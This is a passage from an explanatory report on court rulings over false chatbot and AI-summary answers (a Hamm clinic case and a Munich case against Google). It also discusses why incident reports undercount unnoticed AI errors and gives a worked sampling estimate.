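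On 12 May, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled against the clinic. After receiving a warning letter, the clinic had told the chatbot to give neutral answers to questions containing the German word for a medical specialist, and had added a filter that removed the word from replies. The court treated the ease of these changes as evidence that the clinic had controlled the chatbot all along. The filter would presumably also suppress true statements about other doctors the clinic's website had advertised, who really were specialists. According to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), the ruling was not final as of June, and the clinic may appeal to the Federal Court of Justice.

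A Munich court reached a similar result against Google over false statements in its AI-written search summaries. According to The Star's *Court finds Google liable for false AI answers in landmark case* (2026), the judges noted that the summary gave readers no sign that it might be unreliable, and that Google was liable even though readers could research further. That ruling was not final either. None of these decisions sets a required error rate, but all three companies presented a wrong answer in the same form as a right one.

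### Failures that nobody reports

Every case here is on record because someone noticed a problem and pursued it. Moffatt kept a screenshot and spent months asking for a refund. A passenger who believed the same reply but never applied for a refund would not appear in the records. Claude Code users work with the model all day and can often see when a program fails, so they are unusually likely to notice a decline. An insurance customer whose claim goes to the wrong team may assume the insurer is slow and not report a problem.

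Incident reports are therefore good evidence that a kind of failure happens and of how someone found it, but they can't show how often it goes unnoticed. An operator can estimate this for its own system by comparing complaints with a review of randomly chosen outputs. Suppose the insurer's clerks review 2,500 randomly chosen emails over ten weeks and find errors in 100, or 4%. The component answered 42,500 emails in that time, so about 1,700 of its answers were wrong. If customers and claims teams reported 600 of them, nearly two-thirds went unnoticed.
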